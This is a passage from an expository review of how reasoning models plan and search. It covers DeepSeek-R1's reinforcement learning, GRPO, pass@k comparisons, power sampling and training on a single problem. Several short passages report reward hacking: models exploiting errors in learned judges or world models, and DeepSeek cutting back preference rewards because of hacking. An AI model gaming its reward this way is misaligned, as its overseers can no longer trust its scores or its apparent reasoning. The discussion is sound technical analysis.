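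In both projects, the researchers chose the format of the search and supplied examples of it. Reasoning models soon showed that this was not always necessary. Bush and colleagues compare how their Sokoban agent revises its plans with how DeepSeek-R1 corrects itself in its chains of thought. Reinforcement learning strengthened this self-correction in DeepSeek-R1.

### Learning when to plan and how to improve a plan

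An agent with both a quick policy and a planner has to decide which to use. Labiosa and Hanna (2026), in *When to Plan*, trained a small policy to make this choice. The quick option was a group of four networks trained on a planner's solutions to half of the tasks. The slow option was a planner with a perfect model of the environment. Each move took one unit of time, and planning added half a unit for every move planned.

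On a route of 10 moves, planning therefore uses 15 units in total. Acting at once uses 10 if the quick policy makes no mistakes, so it is the better choice unless it would waste more than 5 moves. The choosing policy bases this decision on the four networks' uncertainty, the distance to the goal, and its own recent choices.

| Task | Learned choice | Best fixed strategy | Always act at once |
|---|---|---|---|
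| Box Push, a small Sokoban | 24.3 | 44.7 | 133.0 |
| Fetch, a robot arm | 12.2 | 30.0 | 132.4 |
| Maze | 19.3 | 24.5 | 56.2 |
| DoorKey, a locked-door puzzle | 25.1 | 27.2 | 135.2 |
| Navigation | 39.6 | 41.2 | 140.8 |

The figures are average costs, so lower is better. The learned choice had the lowest cost on every task, though only narrowly on the last two. When Labiosa and Hanna removed the measure of uncertainty, the cost on Box Push rose from 24.3 to 73.9, so recognising when the quick policy was unreliable mattered a great deal on that task.

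In a further experiment, the quick policy kept learning from what the planner did. The agent planned in unfamiliar situations, but it used the planner less and less, and eventually always acted without planning. This is the AlphaGo Zero loop continued until search is no longer used, as the theory of thought actions predicts. But the main experiments used only 20 tasks per environment, few enough for a network to learn them all. In Go, search remained useful because new positions keep coming up.

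*Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (Sommer and Schilling, 2026) keeps the planning and uses training to reduce the computation it needs. The system starts with an empty plan and runs it through a learned model of the world. A second network estimates how far from the goal the plan would end. A third then changes the whole plan, using that estimate and its gradient, which shows how a small change in each action would affect the estimate. The third network isn't given the task, so it has to learn a general rule for improving plans instead of memorising actions. In Amos's terms this is semi-amortised, because the system still evaluates its objective on every new problem.

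The system simulated 9 plans per decision, compared with 9,000 for the strongest alternative, which samples many plans and concentrates on the best. The system was 13 times as fast for a single robot and 67 times as fast when 50 planners shared a processor. In one test of moving a cube with a robot arm, the system succeeded 92.7 per cent of the time and the alternative 80 per cent. An arm that did nothing would have scored 56 per cent, so the difference is larger than it looks.

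Some of the remaining failures occurred because the world model sometimes predicted that the cube would stick to the arm even when the grip had missed, and the planner had learned to rely on this error. Retraining the model on the failed attempts raised success to 95 per cent. The system needs new training for each world model and each distance to the goal. Sommer and Schilling did not compare it with a fully amortised policy, so their results don't show that planning was necessary.

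### What carries over to language

Mathematics and programming are the uses of language most like games, because they have reliable tests. In other uses, a search has no clear win to work back from, and the robot arm example shows the danger of using a learned judge instead. A model trained against its own estimate of which steps are sound may learn to exploit the errors in that estimate.

Even with a good verifier, language models usually get much less information from each attempt than AlphaGo Zero gets from each game. AlphaGo Zero's search gives the network a target for every move in every position, whereas a verifier that checks only the final answer gives one number for a chain of reasoning that may run to thousands of tokens. Tree search could in principle supply targets for individual steps, but it would need good estimates of the value of an unfinished argument, which are much harder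 to learn than the value of a position in Go.

Jones's exact exchange rate between training and search in Hex will not apply to language models, but the explanation for it should. Questions to a language model vary far more than Hex positions, so a given amount of training probably replaces less search per question. But a widely used model answers so many questions that even a small reduction in search on each can save more compute in total than a large amount of training uses.

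The evidence for hidden plans is the hardest to extend. In the Sokoban networks, each square of the board has its own place in the network's activity, and researchers could guess in advance that a plan would consist of directions on squares. A plan for an argument has no such obvious layout. Bush and colleagues say it is still unknown whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment. Their test method is easier to transfer, because researchers can also edit a language model's activity or its written chain of thought and check whether its behaviour changes to match.

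## Training experiments with language models: explicit search or learned chains

Defining reasoning as search leaves open where the search should happen. A program outside the language model can run it, as in Reasoning via Planning. The model can write out the search, including dead ends, in its chain of thought. Or developers can reward correct final answers and keep whatever chains of thought produce them. If amortisation works, a model that will answer millions of questions should do much of its searching during training. Rewarding correct answers is the simplest way to arrange this because nobody has to design a search.

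### DeepSeek-R1-Zero: reward for answers alone

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, tried this on a very large scale. They started from the base model DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters (37 billion of them used for each token) and had been trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of text. The questions came from mathematics, programming and logic. A program scored each response by comparing the final answer with the known one or by running the model's code on tests. The model also earned a reward for marking off its reasoning from its answer. The reward did not depend on the content of the reasoning, and the model got no worked solutions to imitate before reinforcement learning began.

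The algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), is a version of the policy gradient given earlier. Among other changes, it divides each attempt's weight by the standard deviation of the rewards in its group. If a fraction $p$ of the attempts are correct, each correct attempt gets the weight $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ and each wrong one $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$. A single success among 16 attempts therefore gets a weight of 3.9, compared with 0.94 without the division, so rare successes on hard questions count for much more.

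GRPO also includes the penalty for moving away from a reference model, but Guo and colleagues set $\beta$ to only 0.001. At that value, the ideal policy would multiply the odds of a correct answer by $e^{1000}$, so the penalty hardly limits which policy training can reach. They also replaced the reference model with the current policy every 400 updates, which means the penalty could slow the model's drift but not keep it close to the base model. Their setup is therefore close to the case where $\beta$ is zero and nothing preserves the variety of correct chains.

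Training took 10,400 updates of 512 attempts each, or about 5.3 million attempts, slightly more than the number of games AlphaGo Zero played in its first three days. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for strong American school students, accuracy with one answer per problem (pass@1) rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent, well above the average human competitor's score. Taking the most frequent of 16 answers raised the score to 86.7 per cent.

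The model's responses also grew steadily longer, eventually reaching thousands of tokens, although the reward did not take length into account. The model checked its results and tried alternative approaches more and more often, and at one point in training it suddenly began using the word "wait" more. When Guo and colleagues doubled the maximum length after 8,200 updates, both accuracy and length jumped, presumably because chains cut off at the old limit had received no reward. Like the Sokoban agents that walked in circles to gain time, the model had learned to use more computation when doing so increased its reward, and part of the search had moved into the chain rather than disappearing.

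The base model contributed to the result. Its training text contained a lot of mathematics and code, as well as some web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. Guo and colleagues say that this exposure let the model produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from. In Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*, the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati says that if the right answer is already among the model's 15 or so most probable guesses, training can make it the most probable one. Researchers disagree about whether training does more than this, and the dispute centres on pass@k.

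DeepSeek-R1-Zero's chains were hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. To fix this, Guo and colleagues went back to the base model and first trained it on thousands of chains in a conversational style. The resulting model scored only 59.0 per cent on the AIME. They attribute the low score to the small number of examples, and add that solutions written by people often leave out the checking and rethinking that a model needs. Further training brought the final model, DeepSeek-R1, to 79.8 per cent. DeepSeek-R1-Zero still scored higher on graduate-level science questions (75.8 per cent to 71.5) and on a Chinese school olympiad (88.1 to 78.8), so the chains that work best for a model may not be the ones that people would write.

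### Why step rewards and tree search failed at DeepSeek

DeepSeek's researchers also tried two methods closer to AlphaGo Zero's and abandoned both early, according to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), a study of how research ideas develop.

One method was a process reward model, which scores each step of a chain. The team found it hard to define a single step in general reasoning and to judge whether an intermediate step was correct. A model can also learn to score well with a learned judge without doing the task properly, which is called reward hacking, so the judge needs repeated retraining. The other method was Monte Carlo tree search, which needed a network to estimate the value of an unfinished chain. This network was so hard to train that the model could not keep improving through its own searches.

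These difficulties matter because a step judge has to be very accurate to be useful. In the eight-stage problem, a perfect test of each step cut the work from hundreds of thousands of tries to 40 at most. Suppose instead that the judge always approves the right option but also approves a wrong one 10 per cent of the time, and that the reasoner tries options at random until the judge approves one. Each approved step is then right with probability

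$$\frac{0.2}{0.2+0.8\times0.1}\approx0.71$$

and all eight are right only 7 per cent of the time. If the judge approves just 1 per cent of wrong options, the figure is 73 per cent. Reinforcement learning adds a further problem, because it pushes the model towards exactly those steps that the judge wrongly approves. A reward for the final answer carries much less information per attempt, but in mathematics it is much harder to fool.

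These failures show that the similarity between reasoning and planning is a poor guide to engineering when nobody can reliably estimate the value of a knowledge state. They come from only one team, so they do not rule out step rewards or tree search.

### Weak steps or missing search trees?

In 2023, researchers put a lot of effort into adding tree search to language models and prompting the models to criticise their own work. These methods had limited success, possibly because the models lacked good inference steps rather than a good way to search through them. A search can only use the steps that a model proposes, so a better search helps little if most of those steps are poor. The lack of good steps would also explain why earlier attempts to reward final answers failed.

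The eight-stage problem shows how sharp this effect can be. The last column below gives the chance that a group of 16 attempts contains at least one correct chain. If none of the 16 is correct, the model learns nothing from the question.

| Chance of picking the right step | Chance of a correct chain | At least one success in 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.0003 per cent | 0.004 per cent |
| 0.4 | 0.07 per cent | 1 per cent |
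| 0.6 | 1.7 per cent | 24 per cent |
| 0.8 | 17 per cent | 95 per cent |

Raising the quality of the steps from 0.4 to 0.8 takes the method from nearly useless to nearly always informative. A gradual improvement in base models could therefore look like a sudden breakthrough in reinforcement learning.

In *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason through Learning and Forgetting*, Ni, Nie and colleagues (2025) tested Tree of Thoughts on the number game Countdown. In this search, the model proposes several next steps, rates them and continues from the best. The search raised the success rate of a 7-billion-parameter model from 6.2 to 25 per cent, but a 1.5-billion-parameter model from the same family succeeded 2.2 per cent of the time with or without it.

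In the Blocksworld experiments in Reasoning via Planning, search helped a weak model a great deal, but extra information built into the search made up for much of the weakness in the model's steps. The results are therefore weaker counterevidence than they seem.

### Run-time search against a trained chain

Ni and colleagues also compared run-time search with training, using the same 7-billion-parameter model and the same 1,000 Countdown problems. Times are in minutes on one graphics processor.

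| Method | Problems solved | Time |
|---|---|---|
| One chain, untrained model | 6.2% | 1.0 |
| Tree of Thoughts, untrained model | 25% | 90 |
| Reasoning via Planning, untrained model | 10.2% | 278 |
| One chain, after training on the model's own correct chains | 32.5% | 0.5 |
| One chain, after training on chains from all sources | 57.4% | 0.5 |

Ordinary search programs supplied many of the solutions for the last row. Ni and colleagues extracted individual paths from each search tree, so the training text showed complete lines of calculation without the backtracking between them. They also trained the model to make failed paths less likely, which usually added only one to three percentage points.

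A single chain from the trained model solved more than twice as many problems as the best run-time search, in 1/180 of the time. This is a clear case of amortisation, but the comparison favours training. The search programs could check their results against the rules of the game, while Tree of Thoughts relied on the model's own ratings. The 180-fold speedup also excludes the time spent on training, which drew on a pool of 500,000 problems of one narrow kind.

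The skill did carry over to the Game of 24, a closely related task. The trained model solved 42 per cent of the problems, even though its Countdown training never used 24 as a target. The untrained model with Tree of Thoughts solved 28 per cent.

On the Game of 24, Ni and colleagues got better training data by sampling ordinary chains many times than by using two tree-search methods. Repeated sampling solved 93 per cent of the training problems, and the tree searches solved 69 per cent. Models trained on the sampled solutions then solved 28 per cent of the test problems, compared with 15 per cent for models trained on the tree-search solutions. This favours reward training, which also finds successful solutions by repeated sampling.

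Training at the learning rate that the model's developers had used also reduced the model's success inside a tree search almost to zero. Ni and colleagues suspect that practice in writing solutions weakened the model's ability to judge steps. A much lower learning rate preserved more of this ability but made single chains less accurate.

### Paying a model to explore

Ye, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I*, treat thinking as guided search and look for the simplest training that produces it. They argue that solving a hard problem often depends on an idea that rarely appears in the training text, so a model has to try several ideas in one chain. They therefore gave the model a small reward for longer responses, in addition to the usual reward for a correct answer.

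Models from several families began to backtrack, check their work and consider alternatives when given the extra reward, in programming as well as mathematics. When only answers were rewarded, this happened in only one case, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics. Rewarding answers therefore does not guarantee the search behaviour that emerged in DeepSeek-R1-Zero. That behaviour also depends on the base model and probably on how often the model's training text contained it.

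On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, a trained Llama model with 8 billion parameters scored 73.4 per cent. The original model scored 61.8 per cent when it used the same number of tokens on separate attempts and took the most frequent answer. Tokens seem to help more in one connected chain, where later steps can build on or correct earlier ones. The AIME result is less impressive because the test has only 30 problems. A larger Qwen model improved from 13.3 to 23.3 per cent, which means seven correct answers instead of four.

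One example shows both a benefit and a drawback of rewarding length. The question asks how likely it is that a three-digit number ending in 0 is divisible by 4. A model rewarded only for correct answers overlooked several cases and answered 2/9. The model also rewarded for length listed the ten possible endings, found that five worked and correctly answered 1/2. It reached this answer by its seventh step but kept checking it until the twenty-third.

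### Giving planning its own stage

In *Efficient Agentic Reasoning Through Self-Regulated Simulative Planning*, Deng, Hou and colleagues (2026) argue that waiting for planning to emerge wastes tokens. Their system, SR²AM, separates planning from the rest of the chain of thought. At each turn, the model decides whether to plan. If it does, it writes down the current situation, one or more actions, and the situation it expects after each action. It also reasons freely and can search the web or run code.

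The main version of SR²AM started from a 30-billion-parameter reasoning model. Deng and colleagues collected chains of thought from the much larger DeepSeek-V3.2 and used another model to add plans to them in the new format. They trained SR²AM on about 10,800 examples, then applied reinforcement learning, using a language model to judge whether answers were correct.

Across 11 tests of mathematics, science, table analysis and web research, SR²AM averaged 71.3 per cent with about 5,500 reasoning tokens per task. MiroThinker, an agent of the same size with no separate planning stage, averaged 74.2 per cent with about 11,300 tokens. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 73.2 per cent with the same tools. Since these systems differ in many ways, comparisons between versions of SR²AM are more informative:

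| Training | Average score | Reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Original chains, no added plans | 65.3% | 3,844 |
| Chains with plans | 66.6% | 4,925 |
| Plans written as ordinary text, without the fixed format | 65.2% | 4,602 |
| A plan on every turn | 65.2% | 5,451 |
| Plans alone, without free reasoning | 46.8% | 1,188 |
| Chains with plans, then reinforcement learning | 72.8% | 5,414 |

Before reinforcement learning, adding plans raised the score by 1.3 percentage points and token use by 28 per cent. Removing the free reasoning lowered the score by nearly 20 points, so the model still relied mostly on reasoning outside the plans. Reinforcement learning then added 6.2 points. But the table doesn't include a model that went through the same reinforcement learning without plans, so the planning stage may not have contributed to any of that gain.

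Deng and colleagues ran such a comparison with 8-billion-parameter models. After 400 updates, the version with planning scored 56.2 per cent and the one without it 47.6, and the planning version used 34 per cent fewer tokens. The ordinary model's score had peaked halfway through training, and its chains kept growing until 22 per cent of them hit the length limit. The planning version had also trained on 4,845 worked examples beforehand, so planning may not account for the whole gap. When they built training examples with and without plans from the same model's actions, plans raised the score by 1.2 to 3.5 points.

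Reinforcement learning made SR²AM's plans longer but only slightly more frequent. The share of turns with a plan of two or more steps rose from 5.3 to 14.9 per cent, while the share with no plan fell from 15.6 to 13.6 per cent. More than 70 per cent of turns still had a one-step plan, although one step can cover several actions. The model seems to have learned when planning is worth the tokens, but its plans are rarely deep searches.

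### Choosing problems and controlling length

Ye and colleagues reward longer solutions and Deng and colleagues limit length, yet both report gains. Both approaches probably worked because Ye and colleagues' models initially wrote short solutions and had to learn to explore, while Deng and colleagues' models already wrote thousands of tokens. Guo and colleagues also report that DeepSeek-R1 sometimes overthinks easy questions. It may therefore make sense to encourage length early in training and limit it later.

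The right difficulty also changes as a model improves. Deng and colleagues, like the developers Lambert describes, kept only questions that their model solved some of the time. Developers therefore need a steady supply of harder problems with answers they can check.

### Planning changes to a finished chain

In *Thoughts-as-Planning*, Liu, Yu and Wu (2026) apply planning to whole chains of thought. Each state is a complete chain, and each action edits it, such as by replacing a word, reordering the steps or adding an example. A small network predicts how an edit will affect the result, so the system can compare several sequences of edits without running the language model every time. The method is semi-amortised, like Sommer and Schilling's robot planner.

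Liu and colleagues report 83.7 per cent on GSM8K after an average of 47 edits, against 81.0 per cent for a reinforcement-learning method that needed 150. But these figures are hard to trust. They report 33.9 per cent on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions on which guessing would score about 50. The paper also gives 83.7 and 33.9 as the scores on an instruction-following test and a summarisation test, so some results are probably mislabelled. The method may still work, but these results give little reason to prefer it.

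Even sound results are hard to compare across such different designs. In *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning*, a survey of more than 300 papers, Anand, Ramesh and colleagues (2026) warn that an apparent gain in reasoning may come from the prompt, the verifier or some feature of the benchmark. The controlled comparisons avoid some of these problems. In them, training beats run-time search by a wide margin on a narrow task, and an explicit planning format slightly improves chains that were already good.

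### The dependence on a verifier

Most of these training methods need a verifier to judge which answers are correct. In the theory, reward training steers a model towards the chains it would have written given that the verifier accepted the answer, whether or not the answer is right. Suppose a verifier accepts every right answer and 10 per cent of wrong ones. If the base model is right 15 per cent of the time, 64 per cent of the accepted answers are right. If it is right 1 per cent of the time, only 9 per cent are. A verifier's errors therefore do the most damage on hard problems, where developers most want the model to improve.

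This is why Guo and colleagues used fixed rules to reward reasoning. For writing and conversation, where no such rules exist, they trained a reward model on 66,000 pairs of responses. DeepSeek-V3 compared each pair four times, with the order varied at random. The last stage of reinforcement learning ran for 1,700 updates but used the learned preference rewards only in the final 400, because longer training with them led to reward hacking. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, explains that these rewards could be added then because earlier stages had already made the model's reasoning solid.

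The final model scored 87.6 per cent on AlpacaEval, a test of helpfulness, up from 62.1 per cent for the previous version, while its AIME score barely changed. But AlpacaEval uses a language model as its judge. A model trained on another language model's preferences may score well partly because the judge favours similar answers.

Other methods broaden what counts as a verifier. In SR²AM, a language model judges whether a freely worded answer matches a known one. Hu and colleagues used the probability that a model gives to the known answer. Both methods need a known answer, which nobody can supply for a question like which research project to start next.

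Even where a strict check is possible, it may take more effort than the work itself. Kruer (2026), in *why i'm still bearish on LLMs after navier-stokes*, points to processor design, where a typical project has about three times as many people specifying and testing the chip as designing it. Pure mathematics is the best case, because a theorem's statement is already an exact specification and a program can check the proof. A developer can spread the effort of building a verifier over many training questions, much as training spreads the computation used for search. But Kruer notes that specifications often change as people learn from doing the work, and a check that has to change with every project is much harder to reuse.

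Recent test results fit this picture. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe a "growing chasm" between AI performance on tasks with easily checked results and on open-ended tasks. In their first trials of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers that leading AI agents produced.

The non-profit evaluator METR found a similar gap, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The length of tasks that leading models can complete, measured by how long people need to do them, has been doubling about every four months. But when METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A model that judges arguments worse than people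 do would make a poor verifier of them during training.

These are only a few tasks, and open-ended work may be harder for other reasons, such as the need to keep a long project coherent. We would expect this gap if a lack of verifiers limits training, but the gap does not prove that this is the main cause.

### The case against reinforcement learning

*Against RL*, an essay from Elicit, a company that builds AI tools for research, argues that reinforcement learning is at best an intermediate step towards very capable and safe systems. It predicts that the method will first have astonishing successes, but objects that each update is a quick, fixed reaction to a reward, made without considering what the evidence supports.

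The essay gives the example of a new product feature that few customers use. A good employee would ask whether the design was poor, whether earlier tests had already ruled that out, and whether the feature had become slower after launch. The employee could learn a lot from this one failure, including which conclusions not to draw. A policy gradient would instead make every step that led to the launch a little less likely, and it would take many more launches to identify the step at fault.

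This objection is weakest where attempts are easy to repeat. DeepSeek could make 5.3 million attempts at questions with known answers, and the essay accepts that inefficiency matters less in mathematics and programming. The objection remains strong for most other work, such as launching a product, which a company can't repeat millions of times.

Reasoning models also learn the way the employee does, to some extent. DeepSeek-R1-Zero can detect a contradiction in its reasoning and go back to find the mistake, much as the employee investigates a failure. But what it finds helps only with the current problem. The training update makes this kind of checking more common without recording the particular lesson.

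Elicit also objects that reinforcement learning makes reasoning harder to read and encourages reward hacking. Guo and colleagues partly addressed the first problem by rewarding DeepSeek-R1 for keeping to one language, which slightly reduced performance, but even readable text may not be the reasoning that the model follows. They addressed reward hacking by using fixed rules, which works only where such rules exist.

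As an alternative, the essay proposes systems that reason explicitly about how to change their own beliefs. It suggests that the system around a language model could learn while the model stays fixed. The essay requires any such method to be able to turn more computing power into better answers, but does not yet describe one that has done so.

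## Training experiments with language models: new ability or better odds

A model that solves more problems after reinforcement learning may have gained a new ability, or it may need fewer attempts to solve problems it could already solve. The simplest form of amortisation predicts the second. If training only moves probability between reasoning chains the base model could already write, it should raise success on the first attempt, but the base model should still solve the same problems given enough attempts.

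### What pass@k can show

Let $q$ be the chance that one attempt at a problem succeeds. The chance that at least one of $k$ independent attempts succeeds is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-q)^k$$

| Success rate per attempt | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.001% | 0.02% | 0.3% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 1.6% | 23% |
| 1 in 50 | 2% | 28% | 99.4% |
| 1 in 2 | 50% | 99.998% | 100% |

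Training that raises a model's chance of solving a problem from 1 in 50 to 1 in 2 per attempt greatly improves pass@1 but hardly changes pass@256. An increase from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 50 would look like a new ability, even though the base model could in principle have written the same chain of reasoning. Almost no chain has a probability of exactly zero, so "solvable" always means solvable within some number of attempts.

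The formula's value rises with $q$, so a model that improved on every problem would be ahead at every $k$, as Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *BroRL*. If the base model overtakes the trained one at large $k$, training must have made the model worse at some problems.

### The base model catches up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared how models performed before and after training on mathematics, programming and questions about images. For mathematics, they mainly used Alibaba's open Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, plus Meta's LLaMA-3.1-8B. They drew 128 attempts per problem on most mathematics tests and 1,024 on a few, including the 2024 AIME.

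The trained models did better with one attempt per question ($k=1$), but the base models overtook them somewhere between tens and hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a test with many physics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 per cent ahead at $k=128$. The pattern was the same for programming and image questions.

In a separate run, Yue and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on those and on 821 new ones from the same collection:

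| Updates | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

On new problems, the first 150 updates produced most of the gain in pass@1 and lowered pass@256 by less than a point. The next 300 raised pass@1 by 3.2 points and lowered pass@256 by 4.4. By then the model was doing far better on its training problems than on new ones, so some of the loss may come from training too often on a small set of problems. Of the six training algorithms the team compared, three ended level with the base model's pass@256 on new problems or slightly above it.

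The lists of solved problems are more informative than the averages. The 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 AIME problems at least once. Its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In one batch of programming problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the base model had not solved.

Pass@k can show when training has expanded the range of problems a model can solve. A model of the same size trained on DeepSeek-R1's chains of thought scored well above its base model at every k plotted. It had learned to imitate reasoning steps from a stronger model, which reward alone does not provide.

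Lost variety explains part of the decline. When Yue and colleagues made the trained model's sampling random enough that its output was as varied as the base model's, performance only partly recovered. Adding a small penalty ($\beta=0.001$) for moving away from the base model left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower. In theory a penalty preserves variety, but one this small barely restrains the policy, and it is not obvious why it would lower pass@128.

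Later measurements differ on whether training raises or lowers pass@k at large k. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), training raised the pass@1 of Qwen3-14B by 2.1 points but lowered its pass@64 from 66.7 to 63.3 per cent. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) tested a 1-billion-parameter model on GSM8K and found that training raised both pass@1, from 58.0 to 61.3 per cent, and pass@256, from 94.5 to 96.9. They still conclude that training only sharpens what the model knows, partly because the base model could already solve nearly everything. GSM8K is therefore a poor test for new ability, since it left the model little room for improvement.

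### Lucky guesses and sound chains

AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Someone who made 1,024 random guesses at each problem would get 64 per cent of the problems right, so a model can get a high pass@1,024 without any reasoning.

Yue and colleagues therefore read the chains of thought that led to correct answers on problems a model solved in fewer than 5 per cent of attempts. On GSM8K, the base model solved 25 such problems, 24 of them with at least one sound chain. The trained model also solved 25, 23 of them with at least one sound chain. On the AIME, the base model had a sound chain for five of six problems and the trained model for four of six. The base models also caught up on programming problems, where a program rarely passes a full set of tests by luck.

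In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained by reinforcement learning. Their metric, CoT-Pass@K, counts an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the chain of thought are correct. A smaller model derived from DeepSeek-R1 judged each chain several times.

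The base model again caught up on ordinary pass@k, but under the stricter score the trained model stayed ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME at every $k$ up to 1,024. The 2025 result matters most because that exam took place after the base model's training data ended, so the model could not have memorised the solutions. Scores differed little on two older tests, MATH-500 and AMC23, where the base model solved the problems within a few attempts, either because they were easy or because it had seen them. Training brought no improvement on Minerva.

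This is the best evidence that pass@k overstates base models' reasoning ability, but it relies on a model's judgement of each chain. Wen and colleagues count a chain as correct only if it is complete as well as accurate, and a judge derived from a reasoning model may be biased towards the full, explicit style that reasoning models write. Each AIME also has only 30 problems, so a few of them can produce a clear gap. The AIME 2024 chains that Yue and colleagues read by hand came from a much smaller model, with 7 billion parameters, so their check of soundness is hard to compare directly with that of Wen and colleagues.

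Wen and colleagues also prove that rewarding right answers favours sound chains on average, provided that sound chains reach the right answer more often. Suppose 20 per cent of chains are sound, and sound chains give the right answer 90 per cent of the time and unsound ones 10 per cent. The average reward is 0.26, so sound chains get an average weight of $0.9-0.26=+0.64$ and unsound ones $0.1-0.26=-0.16$. But an unsound chain that happens to reach the right answer, such as the baker's 6 × 3, still gets a positive weight. In the team's training run, the model came to answer nearly all the easy training questions correctly, while a substantial share of its chains remained flawed.

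### Similar gains without training

If training only sharpens the base model's distribution, we should be able to sharpen it directly. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, did this by sampling from $p(z\mid x)^\alpha$, rescaled to sum to 1. With $\alpha$ above 1, likely responses become even more likely.

Lowering the "temperature" is similar to power sampling, but it works one token at a time and gives a different result. Suppose that step $u$ leads to one response with probability 0.4, while step $v$ leads to three with probability 0.2 each. Squaring the probabilities of the two steps gives $0.4^2=0.16$ for $u$ and $0.6^2=0.36$ for $v$, so low-temperature sampling favours $v$. Squaring the probabilities of whole responses gives 0.16 for $u$ and $3\times0.2^2=0.12$ for $v$, so power sampling favours $u$, which leads to the single most likely response. In effect, power sampling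 looks ahead, and *Sample Where You Struggle* (2026) cites a result that shows exactly how. The power distribution's rule for the next token is the low-temperature rule multiplied by a factor for the quality of what can follow. The ideal trained policy has the same form, with the chance of success in place of that factor.

There are too many possible responses to list, so Karan and Du used a standard sampling method. The model writes a draft, then rewrites everything after a randomly chosen point. A rule based on the two versions' probabilities determines which one to keep. They did this ten times for every 192 tokens, with $\alpha=4$. The method uses no verifier or training.

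| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH-500 | HumanEval (programming) | GPQA (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| Reinforcement learning on mathematics | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

Lowering the temperature gave two-thirds of the improvement that reinforcement learning gave on MATH-500, without extra compute. Power sampling gave most of the rest, but it generated about nine times as many tokens. Its answers also stayed varied. At large $k$, it matched the base model's pass@k, while the model trained with reinforcement learning scored lower.

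Karan and Du's largest margin over reinforcement learning, 59.8 points on HumanEval, is weaker evidence than it appears because the comparison is with a Phi-3.5-mini model whose training on mathematics had lowered its programming score from 21.3 to 13.4 per cent.

Power sampling can only work where the base model's most likely chains are correct. In the earlier four-chain example, the correct chains had probabilities of 0.10 and 0.05 and the wrong ones 0.60 and 0.25. Power sampling with $\alpha=4$ would pick the most likely wrong chain 97 per cent of the time and a correct chain less than once in a thousand attempts. Training with a verifier would instead raise the probability of the unlikely correct chains. So Karan and Du have shown that much of the gain on these tests is sharpening, but they have not shown that reward training can do nothing else.

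### Training on a single problem

In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B repeatedly on a single problem. Its score on MATH-500 rose from 36.0 to 73.6 per cent, the same score it reached when trained on a set of 1,209 problems that included this one.

Many different problems worked as training examples. One asks for the wind speed that produces a given pressure on a sail, which requires calculating the cube root of 2,048. The base model could already do most of this problem, and 58 per cent of its answers were 12.7. The official answer, 12.8, is slightly wrong. In training, the model soon gave the official answer every time, yet its scores on other problems kept rising for more than a thousand updates. Eventually it wrote multilingual gibberish when answering the sail problem,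 but it still solved test problems in readable English.

One problem can't teach algebra, geometry and number theory, so the skills must have been in the base model. But the controls raise doubts about whether the gain was mostly reasoning. When Wang and colleagues removed the reward and only encouraged the model to vary its output, its MATH-500 score still rose by 27.4 points. Training towards the impossible answer 929725, which never earned a reward, raised the score to 64.4 per cent. The base model often failed to produce a final answer, and Wang and colleagues attribute much of the improvement, whether from training on one problem or many, to fixing the format of its responses.

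The effect also depends on the model. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct rose from 40.8 to 45.8 per cent after training on one problem, and to 43.2 per cent after training on all 1,209. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that training on a single well-chosen mathematics problem also improved results in physics, chemistry and biology, which again suggests that training brought out a general ability the model already had.

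### Longer chains or better steps

Longer responses explain little of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's improvement on MATH-500 after training. Karan and Du found that the base model's responses averaged 600 tokens and the trained model's 671. Accuracy rose by 29 points with only 12 per cent more text, so most of the gain must come from what the trained model wrote, including a properly formatted answer.

*Scaling Up RL* (2025), a report from the chip company NVIDIA, describes training a model whose reasoning chains were already long. The 1.5-billion-parameter model had learned from DeepSeek-R1's chains. During the second stage of reinforcement learning, its scores kept improving while its responses stayed about the same length. In the third stage, the responses suddenly grew longer, mainly because the model was repeating its answers and failing to stop, and NVIDIA's team began to penalise this.

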